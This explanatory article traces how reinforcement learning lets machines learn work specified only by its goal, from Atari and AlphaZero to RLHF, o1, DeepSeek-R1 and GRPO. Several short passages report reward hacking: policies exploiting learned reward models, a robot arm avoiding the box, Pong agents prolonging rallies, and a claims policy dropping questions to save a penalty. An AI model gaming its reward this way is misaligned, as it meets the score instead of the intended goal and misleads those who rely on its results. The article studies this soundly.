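# Reinforcement learning and the automation of work specified by its goal

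## What does it mean to automate a task by stating its goal?

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a system acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. Its best-known early successes came in board games, video games and simulated robots. Developers now also use it to train language models, the programs behind chatbots and AI agents, for work such as writing software. RL matters for the automation of work because nobody has to set out the steps of a job, as they would in ordinary programming, as long as someone or something can tell a good result from a bad one.

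Processing expense claims is a convenient example because only part of the job is easy to write down. An employee submits receipts after a trip. A clerk compares them with the company's travel policy, queries what looks wrong and pays the rest. Suppose the company wants a machine to do the clerk's work.

The company could hire a programmer to write rules that refuse a hotel bill above a set amount per night, hold any claim that lacks a receipt, and convert foreign currency at the day's rate. This is step-by-step automation, in which people design or program the procedure for each task. Or the company could collect fifty thousand old claims with the clerks' decisions and train a model to predict the decision from the documents. This method doesn't require anyone to write rules, but it does require people to have done the work beforehand, and the model learns the clerks' mistakes along with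 their skill.

The remaining option is to state an outcome. Every claim should end with the right amount paid or a refusal for a valid reason, and the employee should get an answer. The company lets a system attempt claims, scores each finished attempt, and adjusts the system towards whatever scored well. A goal-specified task is one defined by the outcome to reach, with the steps left open. Real products combine all of these options, but they are easier to understand separately first.

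### Where written rules run out

The economists Autor, Levy and Murnane explained in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003) why hand-written rules can automate only some tasks. They called a task "routine" if machines can accomplish it by following explicit programmed rules, whether or not people find it tedious. Most adults find it easy to drive through city traffic or read the handwriting on a personal cheque, but they classed both tasks as nonroutine because nobody could write down the rules people follow to do them. They took this explanation from the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". Machines now do both tasks without anyone having written down those rules.

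The distinction fitted the record of the first decades of computers at work. Autor and colleagues matched official descriptions of American occupations with census and survey data from 1960 to 1998. From the 1970s, labour shifted from routine tasks to analytic and interactive nonroutine tasks, mostly in industries that were computerising fast. This pattern hardly appeared in the 1960s, before computers had spread. But this evidence is about machines that needed explicit instructions, which Autor and colleagues wrote seemed to be the binding constraint "at present". They mentioned neural networks in a footnote, as a technology under development that had so far played little part.

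Autor (2014), in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth*, described two ways in which engineers get past the obstacle. The first is to simplify the surroundings until rules suffice. Robots fit windscreens on an assembly line, for example, but human technicians replace broken ones because every replacement is a little different. The second is to let a machine infer the rules from examples. Autor used the example of recognising a chair. A rule that requires legs, a seat and a back excludes stools, and a looser rule includes tables. An algorithm can instead estimate from many labelled pictures which features make "chair" the likely label, so no one has to define a chair. Autor still had doubts, since chairs are made for sitting on and a machine might not infer that purpose from any number of pictures.

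Learning from examples also requires that somebody has already done the work well, many times and in varied circumstances, and a record of what a clerk did does not show whether it turned out well. A goal requires only a way to recognise success afterwards, which for much work is far easier than doing it. An auditor can confirm in a minute that a payment matches its receipts without any idea how the clerk knew which colleague to ring. In a passage quoted by the software developer and blogger Simon Willison (2025), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote that conventional software easily automates what people can specify, while software produced by training easily automates what they can verify. On his account, a system can practise a task only if the environment allows fresh starts and a great many attempts, and gives a reward. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, by the AI researcher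 Jason Wei, goes further and proposes as a law that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. The law is loose because verifiability has no unit, but it explains why AI progressed early in mathematics and programming.

Polanyi's problem returns when the goal itself is hard to put into words. A finance director may recognise a well-handled dispute and still be unable to write a test for it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) uses "subjectivity" for the extent to which success is a matter of preference, and gives designing a compelling logo as an example. Such tasks typically need a person to judge the results over repeated rounds of feedback.

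### The terms and the objective

RL uses a few terms to describe any such job. The environment is the real or simulated setting in which the system acts during training, including the actions it allows. Here it might be a copy of the company's claims software loaded with old claims. An action is anything the system can do next, such as opening an attachment, e-mailing the employee or approving a payment. The policy is the rule that chooses the next action in each situation. Today it is usually a neural network, a large mathematical function whose adjustable numbers, called parameters, are set during training. An attempt, also called a rollout, trajectory or episode, is one try at the job, from opening the claim to closing it. The reward is a number that scores what the system did, and the grader is the program, model or person that produces it. A reward from an automatic check, such as a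 comparison with a known correct payment, is called a verifiable reward.

OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of a beginner's course in RL, puts the whole aim into one formula. For attempts that one could list one by one, it comes to this:

J(π) = Σ P(τ | π) · R(τ)

π (pi) stands for the policy and τ (tau) for an attempt, the full sequence of situations and actions. R(τ) is the attempt's total reward, r₀ + r₁ + … + rₙ, where rₜ is the reward at step t and n is the last step. P(τ | π) is the probability of the attempt τ when the policy π chooses the actions, and Σ adds up the products over every possible attempt. J(π) is therefore the average total reward the policy would earn over a very large number of attempts, and RL is the search for the policy that makes it largest. For work without a natural end, such as keeping a warehouse stocked, designers usually multiply each reward by γ (gamma),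 a number between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay, which keeps the sum finite.

The reward determines which policy counts as better. Suppose a correctly closed claim earns 1 and any other claim earns 0. A policy that pays every claim as submitted gets 80% of them right, so its J is 0.80. A policy that always e-mails the employee first gets 95% right, so its J is 0.95. If the designer then subtracts 0.2 for every e-mail, to save people's time, the second policy's J drops to 0.75. The policy that never asks questions now scores higher, even though nobody told the system to stop asking them.

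Training moves towards a higher J by repeating the same steps thousands or millions of times. The system makes several attempts at a claim, the grader scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters so that the actions in the better attempts become more probable and those in the worse ones less so. Training changes only the policy, although the probability of an attempt also depends on which claims arrive and how the software and the employees respond. Because the policy chooses by probability, it sometimes does something unusual. Without this variation, the system could never learn that calling the hotel settles a dispute faster than sending three e-mails, but too much variation wastes attempts. Balancing new actions against ones that already work is an old problem in the field, and it has no general solution.

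The formula assumes that one number can stand for everything the company cares about, including correct payments, quick answers, and employees who do not feel accused of fraud. Researchers call this assumption the reward hypothesis. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) compares writing a reward to writing a contract. Neither covers every contingency, so a reward always leaves out some of what the designer wanted.

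### What a language model brings

A policy that started from nothing would click at random and almost never close an expense claim correctly, so nearly every attempt would score zero and training would have nothing to reinforce. A much better starting point is a language model, a neural network that developers train on an enormous body of text to predict the next word or fragment of a word. Hadfield and Koh write that current models have hundreds of billions of parameters, and they describe the ability to solve problems as a strange and largely unexplained by-product of that training.

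Before any RL, the model is called the base model. It can already write passable text about invoices, exchange rates and awkward letters to colleagues, because predicting such text well requires a good deal of information about the subject. It has in effect learned by copying, from more text than any company's archive could hold, so it continues a text plausibly whether or not that continuation gets the claim paid correctly. Developers therefore add further training, including RL. In RL terms, the text so far is the situation, the next piece of text is the action, which may operate software, and the finished sequence with its effects is the attempt.

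With language models, "stating the goal" can also mean giving a trained model an instruction, such as "settle the October travel claims", rather than defining the reward used in training. Usually no grader scores the result. Hadfield and Koh describe AI agents as systems that take general instructions like this one, then form and carry out complex plans on their own. Their example is an instruction to make $1 million on a retail web platform, starting with $100,000. A company that buys such an agent states a goal without training anything, and relies on the training the developer did on other work.

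### Tasks, jobs and goals

Most forecasts about automation count tasks, using a definition from economics. Autor and Price (2013), in *The Changing Task Composition of the US Labor Market*, define a task as a unit of work activity that produces output, and a skill as a worker's stock of capabilities for performing tasks. On this view a job is a bundle of tasks. A claims clerk reads receipts, does sums, resolves discrepancies, writes to colleagues and occasionally calms someone down, and a machine may take over some of these tasks and leave the rest. The machine need not do them the way the clerk did. Autor and colleagues pointed out that cash machines replaced much of what bank tellers do, although the machines cannot verify a signature or make polite conversation.

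A goal can span many such tasks. "Settle the October claims" covers every item in the clerk's bundle, and the system has to find out which items there are and what order to take them in. Tomašev and colleagues treat this as a matter of granularity, with coarser objectives leaving more of the breaking-down to whoever receives them. The number of tasks that can be automated therefore doesn't directly show how many goals can be, and a goal may be easier or harder to automate than its separate tasks suggest. A system that handles the whole job may save hand-overs between people and machines, but errors compound. Autor drew here on an economic model in which the failure of any one step ruins the product. If a goal takes ten steps and the system gets each right 95% of the time, independently and with no chance to repair a mistake, it reaches the goal in only about 60% of attempts.

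### Three meanings of "automatable"

People who disagree about whether a job is automatable are often discussing different properties. A task is learnable in training if a policy can come to score well on it in some environment that developers are able to build. Karpathy and Wei have this property in mind. A task is reliable in use if the trained system also succeeds consistently on real cases, including ones missing from the training set, such as a claim with a handwritten receipt in Hungarian. A system may learn a task in training but be unreliable in use, and it may also do acceptable work on tasks it never practised. Karpathy expects the latter for tasks nobody can check, though more by luck than by design.

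The third meaning is economic, that the task is worth giving to the system at its cost. Autor distinguished this from technical feasibility when he wrote in 2014 that warehouses had no "technologically viable or cost-effective" robot to replace the human pickers who fetch goods from the shelves. For office work, much of the cost is in checking the results. Let h be the cost of having the clerk handle a claim, c the cost of running the system on it, v the cost of checking the result and p the share of claims the system gets right. If the check catches every error and the clerk redoes the failures from scratch, a claim costs c + v + (1 − p)h on average, and the system is cheaper than the clerk alone only when c + v is less than p · h.

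Suppose the clerk needs six minutes per claim and the system is right nine times in ten. If checking takes five minutes, the company saves less than half a minute per claim, and the system's running costs may cancel out that saving. If checking takes thirty seconds, even a system that is wrong half the time saves two and a half minutes. Tomašev and colleagues make the same point about high-stakes work, where monitoring and assurance can be so expensive that a human is cheaper. When errors get past the check, it also matters whether anyone can undo them. A mistake in a draft e-mail takes a moment to correct, but an e-mail already sent to a client, or a database already deleted, may cost more than the system ever saved.

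## Which advances first let machines learn from a goal instead of instructions?

For much of its history, RL required people to specify much more than the goal. A program that learned to play from pictures usually needed a programmer to choose which features of the picture mattered, such as the position of a ball. TD-Gammon, a backgammon program of the early 1990s, reached a superhuman level by playing against itself. The same method did less well at chess, Go and draughts, so many researchers concluded that backgammon was a special case, perhaps because the dice forced the program to explore. From 2013 onwards, researchers removed these human contributions one at a time.

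### Learning from the screen and the score

Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, removed the hand-made features. Their system at the AI company DeepMind played 1980s video games. Its neural network, which they called a deep Q-network (DQN), received the last four screen images, shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels, and output one number for each available joystick action. The number Q(s, a) estimates the total future score, with later points discounted by γ, if the player takes action a in situation s and plays as well as possible afterwards. The system picked the action with the highest number.

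Points may arrive thousands of steps after the move that earned them, so nobody can say at once what a move was worth. DQN gets round this by correcting each estimate with a slightly later one. After every step the training program computes a target:

y = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, and the maximum is over all the actions a′ available there. If the game has ended, the target is r. The program then adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the squared error (y − Q(s, a))². Suppose the network's estimate for a move is 8, the move earns no reward, and the best action on the next screen has an estimated value of 10. With γ at 0.99 the target is 9.9, so training raises the estimate. Over many repetitions, value spreads backwards from the moments when points arrive to the moves that led there.

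Learning from frames in the order they arrive works badly, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical and because a policy that starts moving left soon sees little except the left of the screen. Mnih and colleagues therefore stored the most recent million frames and trained on random samples of them, a technique called experience replay. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions*, which describes the fuller version of DQN published in *Nature* in 2015, reports that performance fell severely when researchers switched experience replay off. To explore, the system at first chose every action at random, then reduced the share of random actions to one in ten over the first million frames.

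Using the same network design and settings for every game, DQN beat all earlier learning methods on six of seven Atari games and a human expert on three. People still supplied the score and adjusted it for training. Because scores differ greatly in size between games, Mnih and colleagues counted every gain as +1 and every loss as −1, which removed the difference between large and small rewards. Aske Plaat writes in *Learning to Play* (2020) that a network trained for one Atari game could not play another well.

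### Learning to plan with the rules, then without them

Chess programs in 2017 relied on decades of human expertise. Stockfish, one of the strongest, had a book of openings, a table of solved endgames and a formula that weighed hand-chosen features such as pawn structure and king safety. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, which started from random play with only the rules.

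AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. Given a position, the network puts out a probability p for each move and a value v, its estimate of the game's result. The search then plays out 800 short simulations from that position. Each one follows moves that have a high probability, have led to good positions so far, or have had few visits. The share of simulations that went through each move gives a second set of probabilities, π, which is usually better than the network's own because it reflects looking ahead. AlphaZero plays a move according to π, does the same for the opponent, and continues to the end of the game, which the rules score as z: +1, 0 or −1. Training then minimises

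l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term pulls the predicted result towards the real one, and the second pulls the network's move probabilities towards those of the search. The last term keeps the parameters θ small, and c sets how strongly it does so.

Suppose the network gives a queen sacrifice a probability of 5%, but the positions after it look so good that 400 of the search's 800 simulations choose it. Training then moves the 5% towards 50%. The next search starts with a better guess, looks further along the promising lines and produces a better training target. Training on the final result z keeps this loop directed at winning.

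Silver and colleagues used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to generate AlphaZero's practice games. They generated 44 million games of chess in 9 hours, 24 million of shogi (Japanese chess) in 12 hours and 21 million of Go in 34 hours. In 100 chess games against Stockfish, AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none. It beat Elmo, a champion shogi program, by 90 games to 8 with two draws, and won 60 of 100 Go games against an earlier DeepMind system that had trained for three days. It examined about 80,000 chess positions per second to Stockfish's 70 million, so its network was evidently picking out the lines worth examining. However, Silver and colleagues trained a separate copy for each game, and the search depended on a perfect simulator, in which the game's rules supplied the next position for every move considered.

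Few settings outside board games come with such rules. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, a system that searches without them. MuZero turns what it observes into a list of numbers called a hidden state. One part of its network takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the next hidden state and the immediate reward. Another part predicts, from any hidden state, which moves are promising and the eventual outcome. The search uses only these predictions. Training runs the predictions five steps ahead along games already played and adjusts the network to match the rewards, later outcomes and search results from those games.

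The hidden state only has to support accurate predictions of reward, value and good moves, which is much less work than predicting every pixel. It doesn't have to depict the board or the screen. Similarly, someone chasing a missing receipt needs to guess whether the employee will reply in time, but can ignore the rest of the employee's week.

MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. On 57 Atari games its median score was 2,041%, on a scale where random play is 0% and a human tester is 100%. That took 20 billion frames per game, more than ten years of play at the console's 60 frames a second. A version trained on 200 million frames per game, about 39 days of play, reached 731%. MuZero learned without being given the rules, but it still relied on the real game for the legal moves in the current position and the result of each game, so people had to supply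 a working game for it to practise in. Planning helped less on Atari than in Go. Extra search stopped improving Atari scores at about 100 simulations per move, perhaps because the learned model was less accurate there.

### Making the goal an input

DQN, AlphaZero and MuZero trained each network for one fixed goal, so a new goal meant training again. *Universal Value Function Approximators* (Schaul, Horgan and colleagues, 2015) proposed giving the network the goal as well as the situation. An ordinary value function V(s) estimates how much reward will follow from situation s, and the paper's version, V(s, g), adds the goal g as an input. The version for choosing actions is Q(s, a, g), where a is the action.

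In the simplest case a goal is a situation to reach, such as a square in a maze, and reaching it earns 1. The learning rule is DQN's with g added throughout:

Q(s, a, g) ← α · [r_g + γ_g · max Q(s′, a′, g)] + (1 − α) · Q(s, a, g)

The reward r_g and the discount γ_g now depend on the goal, and γ_g drops to zero once the system reaches it. The parameter α sets how far each update moves the old estimate. A single step through the maze can update the estimates for many goals, because the step leads to the same square whatever the system was trying to reach.

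The network can also estimate values for goals that it never practised, since the route to one square is mostly the same as the route to its neighbour. Schaul and colleagues pictured the values as a table with a row for each situation and a column for each goal, and found that a few numbers per row and per column were enough to reconstruct most of it. In a maze of four rooms, they trained a network on the correct values for goals in three rooms, then tested it on goals in the fourth. It scored only 24%, where random movement scores 0 and perfect play 100%. Earlier training also made new goals faster to learn, and in another maze the trained network reached good performance after 1,000 samples, compared with 100,000 from scratch.

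They set aside "the thorny issue of where goals come from, and how they are represented". In the mazes, a goal was a picture of the desired situation or a code for it. In the video game Ms Pacman, it was the screen coordinates of a pellet to eat.

### Learning from failed attempts

Giving a system many goals doesn't help if it never reaches any of them. The easiest reward to write depends only on whether the task is done, so the system learns nothing from it until an attempt succeeds. The usual remedy is a shaped reward, which gives partial credit for progress, but designing one takes skill and knowledge of the task. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced a way to learn from the simple reward without shaping it.

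Andrychowicz and colleagues illustrated the problem with a toy task, which is to turn one random row of n bits, each 0 or 1, into another. Each action flips one bit, an attempt lasts n steps, and every step that leaves the row different from the target earns −1. With 13 bits there are 2¹³ = 8,192 possible rows. An attempt passes through at most 14 of them, so random flipping finds the target at best about once in 585 attempts. With 40 bits there are about 1.1 trillion rows, and the chance is at best one in 27 billion. The researchers write that standard algorithms are bound to fail beyond 40 bits because every reward they receive will be −1. In their experiment plain DQN solved the task only up to 13 bits.

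The method in "Hindsight Experience Replay" stores every attempt a second time with a different goal, one that the attempt did reach. Suppose a system must change four bits from 0000 to 1110 by flipping one bit at a time. It flips the first bit, then the fourth, then the fourth again, then the second, and ends at 1100. Because it never reached the target, every step earned −1. In the second copy, the training program replaces the target with 1100 and recomputes the rewards. The last flip, from 1000 to 1100, reaches the new target and earns 0. The network receives the target as an input, so it can learn from this to flip the second bit whenever that bit differs from the target, whatever the target is. With this relabelling, DQN solved the task for up to 50 bits.

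Relabelling is valid because the goal affects which actions the system chooses but not what those actions do. It requires a learning rule, like DQN's, that can use experience from a policy other than the current one. For any situation, a program must also be able to name a goal that the situation satisfies. This is easy for a box on a table, since the goal reached is wherever the box ended up.

Andrychowicz and colleagues tested this relabelling method on a simulated robot arm that had to push a box, slide a puck to a spot beyond its reach, or lift a box into the air. The reward depended only on whether the object was close enough to its target. A standard algorithm learned none of the tasks without relabelling and nearly perfected all of them with it. The lifting policy later worked on a physical arm. For the lifting task, they started half the training attempts with the box already in the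 gripper, but later found this unnecessary. The shaped rewards they tried all failed, with or without relabelling. In some of those runs, the arm learned not to touch the box because the reward penalised moving it the wrong way.

### When nobody can write the score

All of these methods need a formula or program that recognises success. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to train systems for goals that people can recognise but cannot express in code, such as a good backflip. RL can need thousands of hours of experience, so having a person score every attempt would take far too much human time. They trained a second network, the reward model, to predict people's judgements and do most of the scoring.

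A person watches two clips of the system's behaviour, one or two seconds long, and says which is better. Christiano and colleagues found that people compared clips more consistently than they gave absolute scores. The reward model assigns a number r̂ to every moment of a clip, and the sum over the clip determines how likely a person is to prefer it:

P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(Σr̂₁) / [exp(Σr̂₁) + exp(Σr̂₂)]

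If the sums are 2 for clip 1 and 1 for clip 2, the predicted chance that the person prefers clip 1 is about 73%. Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the recorded choices. Meanwhile, an ordinary RL algorithm trains the policy on the predicted rewards, and the policy produces new clips to compare. The program chose many of the questions by training several reward models and asking people about the pairs of clips on which the models' predictions differed most.

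Learning from human comparisons took little human time. People spent between 30 minutes and five hours per task and judged less than 1% of the system's experience. With 700 comparisons, simulated robots performed nearly as well on most tasks as systems trained on the true reward. A simulated hopping robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons in under an hour, without a formula for a backflip. For Atari games, Christiano and colleagues used 5,500 comparisons, and the results were more uneven. In Q*bert, the system trained on human comparisons never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are hard to judge. The results from real people also came from a single run per task, so they show that the method can work but give weaker evidence of how reliably it does.

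The comparisons also have to continue as the system changes. When the researchers used only comparisons from the start of training, the system playing the table-tennis game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies. This happened because the reward model had learned only part of how the game is scored.

### Many goals in one system

By 2021 DeepMind was giving agents their goals as input and training them on a very large number of goals. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes XLand, a simulated three-dimensional world in which a program generates landscapes, objects and games for up to three players. A goal combines simple relations such as "near", "on", "seeing" and "holding" with "and", "or" and "not". For example, a player's goal might be either to hold a purple sphere while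 near a yellow one or to see an opponent. In hide and seek, one player's goal is to see the other, whose goal is to stay unseen. A player receives a reward of 1 at each step when its goal is true and 0 otherwise, so the goal also defines the reward.

Stooke and colleagues trained agents on about 700,000 such games, and the training program kept changing the selection to suit what the agents could currently do. A fixed selection did not produce the same breadth of ability. The final agent earned some reward in every held-out test level that a human could solve, though this is a low bar because a goal that holds for a single step counts. It also played a version of Capture the Flag, though no such game had appeared in training. Stooke and colleagues describe the agent's behaviour as generally useful rather than optimal for any particular game. Often the agent moved objects around until its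 goal happened to become true and then stopped.

Another 100 million steps of practice on a new task could improve the agent drastically, while training from scratch often failed completely. The extra practice took about 30 minutes of computing, but would take about five months at the game's normal speed.

### What was still missing

Five months of play is practical only inside a simulator, where thousands of copies can run at once and the system can start again after every failure. All of these systems learned in simulators, including the policy for the physical arm. A company can copy its claims software and reload old claims, but it cannot copy the employees who answer the queries, and it would not let a system send real people millions of random e-mails. The problem is worse for robots and industrial plants.

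None of these systems could take an arbitrary goal in words. XLand came closest, but its agent could receive only goals made from a fixed list of relations between a few coloured shapes, players and floors, which could not express "tidy the room". Christiano and colleagues described each task in a sentence or two of ordinary language, but only the people judging the clips read the descriptions. The policy never received them, so each new goal required new comparisons and new training. To act on an instruction directly, a system would need to connect words with a very wide range of situations before it began to practise, and none of these systems had learned any language.

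## How did reinforcement learning make written goals trainable?

A language model can take a goal written as an ordinary sentence, and it can reach some goals before any RL training, so RL has successes to reinforce. For example, a base model whose training text included many solved equations may solve a new one on its third or thirtieth try, and a grader can identify the successful try.

In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company DeepSeek attributed their results to the amount of mathematics and code their base model had processed. They wrote that this let the model produce plausible candidate solutions, and RL could then favour the good ones. In Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati described this as a change of ranking, in which training can move the correct answer to first place if it is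 among the base model's fifteen most probable answers.

### Rewards from people's judgements

The method of Christiano and colleagues needed new human comparisons for every goal. OpenAI removed that requirement for text. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) began with GPT-3, which could continue almost any text but often did not do what its user had asked. The researchers had people compare different answers to written requests, or prompts, that users had submitted. They then used those preferences as the reward for RL, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

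The policy takes the prompt as input, so a single round of training can cover every kind of request in the collection. The resulting model, InstructGPT, had the same architecture as GPT-3, but human raters found its answers more appropriate, and it followed explicit constraints in the instruction more reliably.

A reward model only estimates what people prefer, and a policy that trains against it for too long can find answers that score well without being good. Developers usually hold the policy back with a penalty for drifting away from its starting point. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), an earlier DeepSeek paper, gives the reward for each token (a word or fragment of a word) as

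r = r_φ − β · log(π_θ / π_ref)

Here r_φ is the reward model's score, and π_θ and π_ref are the probabilities that the current policy and a fixed reference model give the token. β sets the strength of the penalty. If training has doubled a token's probability, the penalty is β · log 2, or about 0.69β.

### Rewards from checked answers

In mathematics and programming, a program can often replace the reward model by comparing an answer with the known one or running the code. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, a model trained with large-scale RL that writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. Barber and Denain, who interviewed people in the industry for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, report that the training problems were in mathematics and coding and had verifiable answers.

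OpenAI tested o1 on the 2024 AIME, a 15-question contest for strong American secondary-school students. It solved 74% of the problems on average with one attempt each, compared with 12% for OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised o1's score to 83%. Accuracy improved steadily with more RL and with more time spent on each question. AlphaZero needed a separate search program to look ahead, but *o1 a technical primer* describes o1 as doing something like a search inside its chain of thought, where it can drop one approach and try another. On some language tasks, however, human raters did not prefer an early version of o1 to GPT-4o.

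OpenAI published little about how it trained o1, but Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek described their method in detail. They trained R1-Zero by applying RL directly to a base model of 671 billion parameters, without first training it on worked solutions. The RL questions included 26,000 in mathematics, 17,000 programming-contest problems, 8,000 bugs to fix, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles. They left out mathematical proofs because it was hard to determine whether a proof was correct.

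A mathematics answer earned a reward of 1 if it matched the reference and 0 otherwise, and code had to pass tests. A second reward, with equal weight, went to answers that kept the reasoning in a marked-off passage, but the content of the reasoning was not scored. Each training step used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each, and training ran for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million attempts.

During training, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and to 86.7% when the researchers combined 16 answers per question. Its answers grew steadily longer as it began to check its working and try alternatives, and at one point its use of the word "wait" suddenly increased. Guo and colleagues write that they did not explicitly teach the model how to reason. However, the base model had already seen a great deal of reasoning in its training text, and they acknowledge that some of it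 probably came from OpenAI's models. The model therefore learned without worked solutions only during the RL stage.

R1-Zero's written reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To make the released model, R1, the researchers first trained the base model on a few thousand solutions written in a readable, conversational style. They then applied RL, trained on about 800,000 further examples, and finished with another round of RL that also rewarded helpful and harmless answers to general requests. The table gives some of both models' scores in per cent.

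| Test | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 77.9 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 (Chinese mathematics olympiad) | 88.1 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.8 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 50.0 | 65.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 43.2 | 49.2 |
| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 46.6 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests, win rate) | 24.7 | 87.6 |

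R1-Zero was the better model on the science test and the Chinese olympiad, so training on checked answers alone had worked well in those subjects. It was far worse at following exact instructions and at general requests, which its training had not rewarded. Software repair improved only modestly. Guo and colleagues explain that checking attempts at software tasks took so long that they had not applied RL to them extensively.

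### From scores to a changed model

R1-Zero's training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), comes from *DeepSeekMath*. It compares each attempt with other attempts at the same question. The current model writes a group of attempts, the grader gives each one a reward rᵢ, and the training program turns the rewards into advantages:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation

Suppose the model makes 8 attempts at a question, of which 2 are right and earn a reward of 1, and 6 are wrong and earn 0. The mean reward is 0.25. The standard deviation, which measures how far rewards typically lie from the mean, is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.43. Each correct attempt has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.43 = +1.73, and each wrong one −0.25 / 0.43 = −0.58. Training makes every token in the two correct attempts more probable and every token in the six wrong ones less so. A correct attempt's advantage is larger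 when successes are rarer. It would be +2.65 with one success in 8, but only +0.38 with seven.

The program then adjusts the parameters to raise the following quantity, averaged over all tokens and attempts:

min[ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A] − β · KL

The ratio ρ is the token's probability under the updated model divided by its probability when the model wrote the attempt. The clip function limits ρ to between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, so changing the token's probability further brings no extra gain. With ε at 0.2, raising the probability of a token in a successful attempt from 10% brings no gain beyond 12%. This prevents one lucky group of attempts from changing the model too much. The KL term measures how far the model has moved from a reference copy. For R1-Zero, Guo and colleagues set the term's weight, β, at only 0.001 and replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps,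 which let the model gradually move a long way. The updated model then attempts new questions, and the cycle repeats.

An older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains a second network, usually about as large as the policy, to predict the final reward from a partial answer. That prediction is difficult when a model may later reverse its early conclusions. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, so it doesn't need the second network. In DeepSeek's comparison on mathematics problems, PPO came close to GRPO after careful tuning, so GRPO's advantage was mostly that it used less memory and computation.

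If all 8 attempts fail or all 8 succeed, every reward equals the mean, and the model learns nothing about which attempts to favour. The standard deviation is also zero, so each advantage would be zero divided by zero. *AgentMath* (2025), which uses GRPO to train a model that solves mathematics problems with tools, adds a small constant to the denominator to make the advantage exactly zero. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses DAPO, a variant of GRPO that keeps only groups with at least one right and one wrong attempt.

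The base model's success rate determines which written goals RL can begin to teach. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With a success rate of 2%, a group of 64 attempts has a 73% chance of containing a success to reinforce. With a success rate of 0.1%, the chance is only 6%, so about 94 in 100 groups provide nothing to reinforce.

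Several people whom Barber and Denain interviewed wanted a success rate of at least 2 or 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. They also wanted tasks of varied difficulty, because practice on easier tasks can help the model start to solve ones it has always failed. One interviewee suggested dropping a task once the model solves it in about 70% of attempts.

In Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025), the AI researcher Huan Sun said that almost all of that year's RL work on language models might have drawn on R1 in some way. Researchers have since changed many details. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues found in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* that a different formula, CISPO, reached higher final accuracy than DAPO or GRPO, and that longer training could not make up for a method whose accuracy levels off at a low value.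 DeepSeek still trained with groups of answers in 2026. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports no new algorithm for this stage of training and attributes essentially all the gains to larger, more varied and more checkable sets of tasks and environments.

### Credit for early steps

GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. Suppose the 8 attempts in the example are attempts to settle a foreign expense claim. Four begin by looking up the exchange rate, and both successes are among those four. The advantages of those four add up to 2 × 1.73 − 2 × 0.58, or about +2.3, and those of the other four add up to about −2.3. Training therefore makes looking up the rate more probable, even though no grader scored that step.

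The method is crude because it gives every action in an attempt the same credit. If one of the successful attempts also opened an irrelevant e-mail, that action gets +1.73 too. The credit for useless actions cancels out only over many groups, where they turn up about as often in failures as in successes. An attempt with hundreds of actions contains many more useless actions, and a single score at the end gives little information about each action.

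One remedy is to score each step, which researchers call process supervision. *DeepSeekMath* explored a version in which a reward model scores each step of the working and the program normalises those scores as before. A token's advantage is then the sum of the normalised scores from its step to the end. Suppose the three steps of an attempt receive normalised scores of +0.5, +0.5 and −1.5. Tokens in the first step get an advantage of −0.5, those in the second −1, and those in the third −1.5. The step that went wrong gets the largest penalty, but the sound steps before it are also penalised.

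Process supervision depends on a method of scoring steps that stays reliable while the policy trains against it. For R1's reasoning tasks, Guo and colleagues decided against learned reward models, whether for steps or for final answers, because they had seen policies exploit them during long training. Retraining the reward models to keep up would also have taken a lot of computing.

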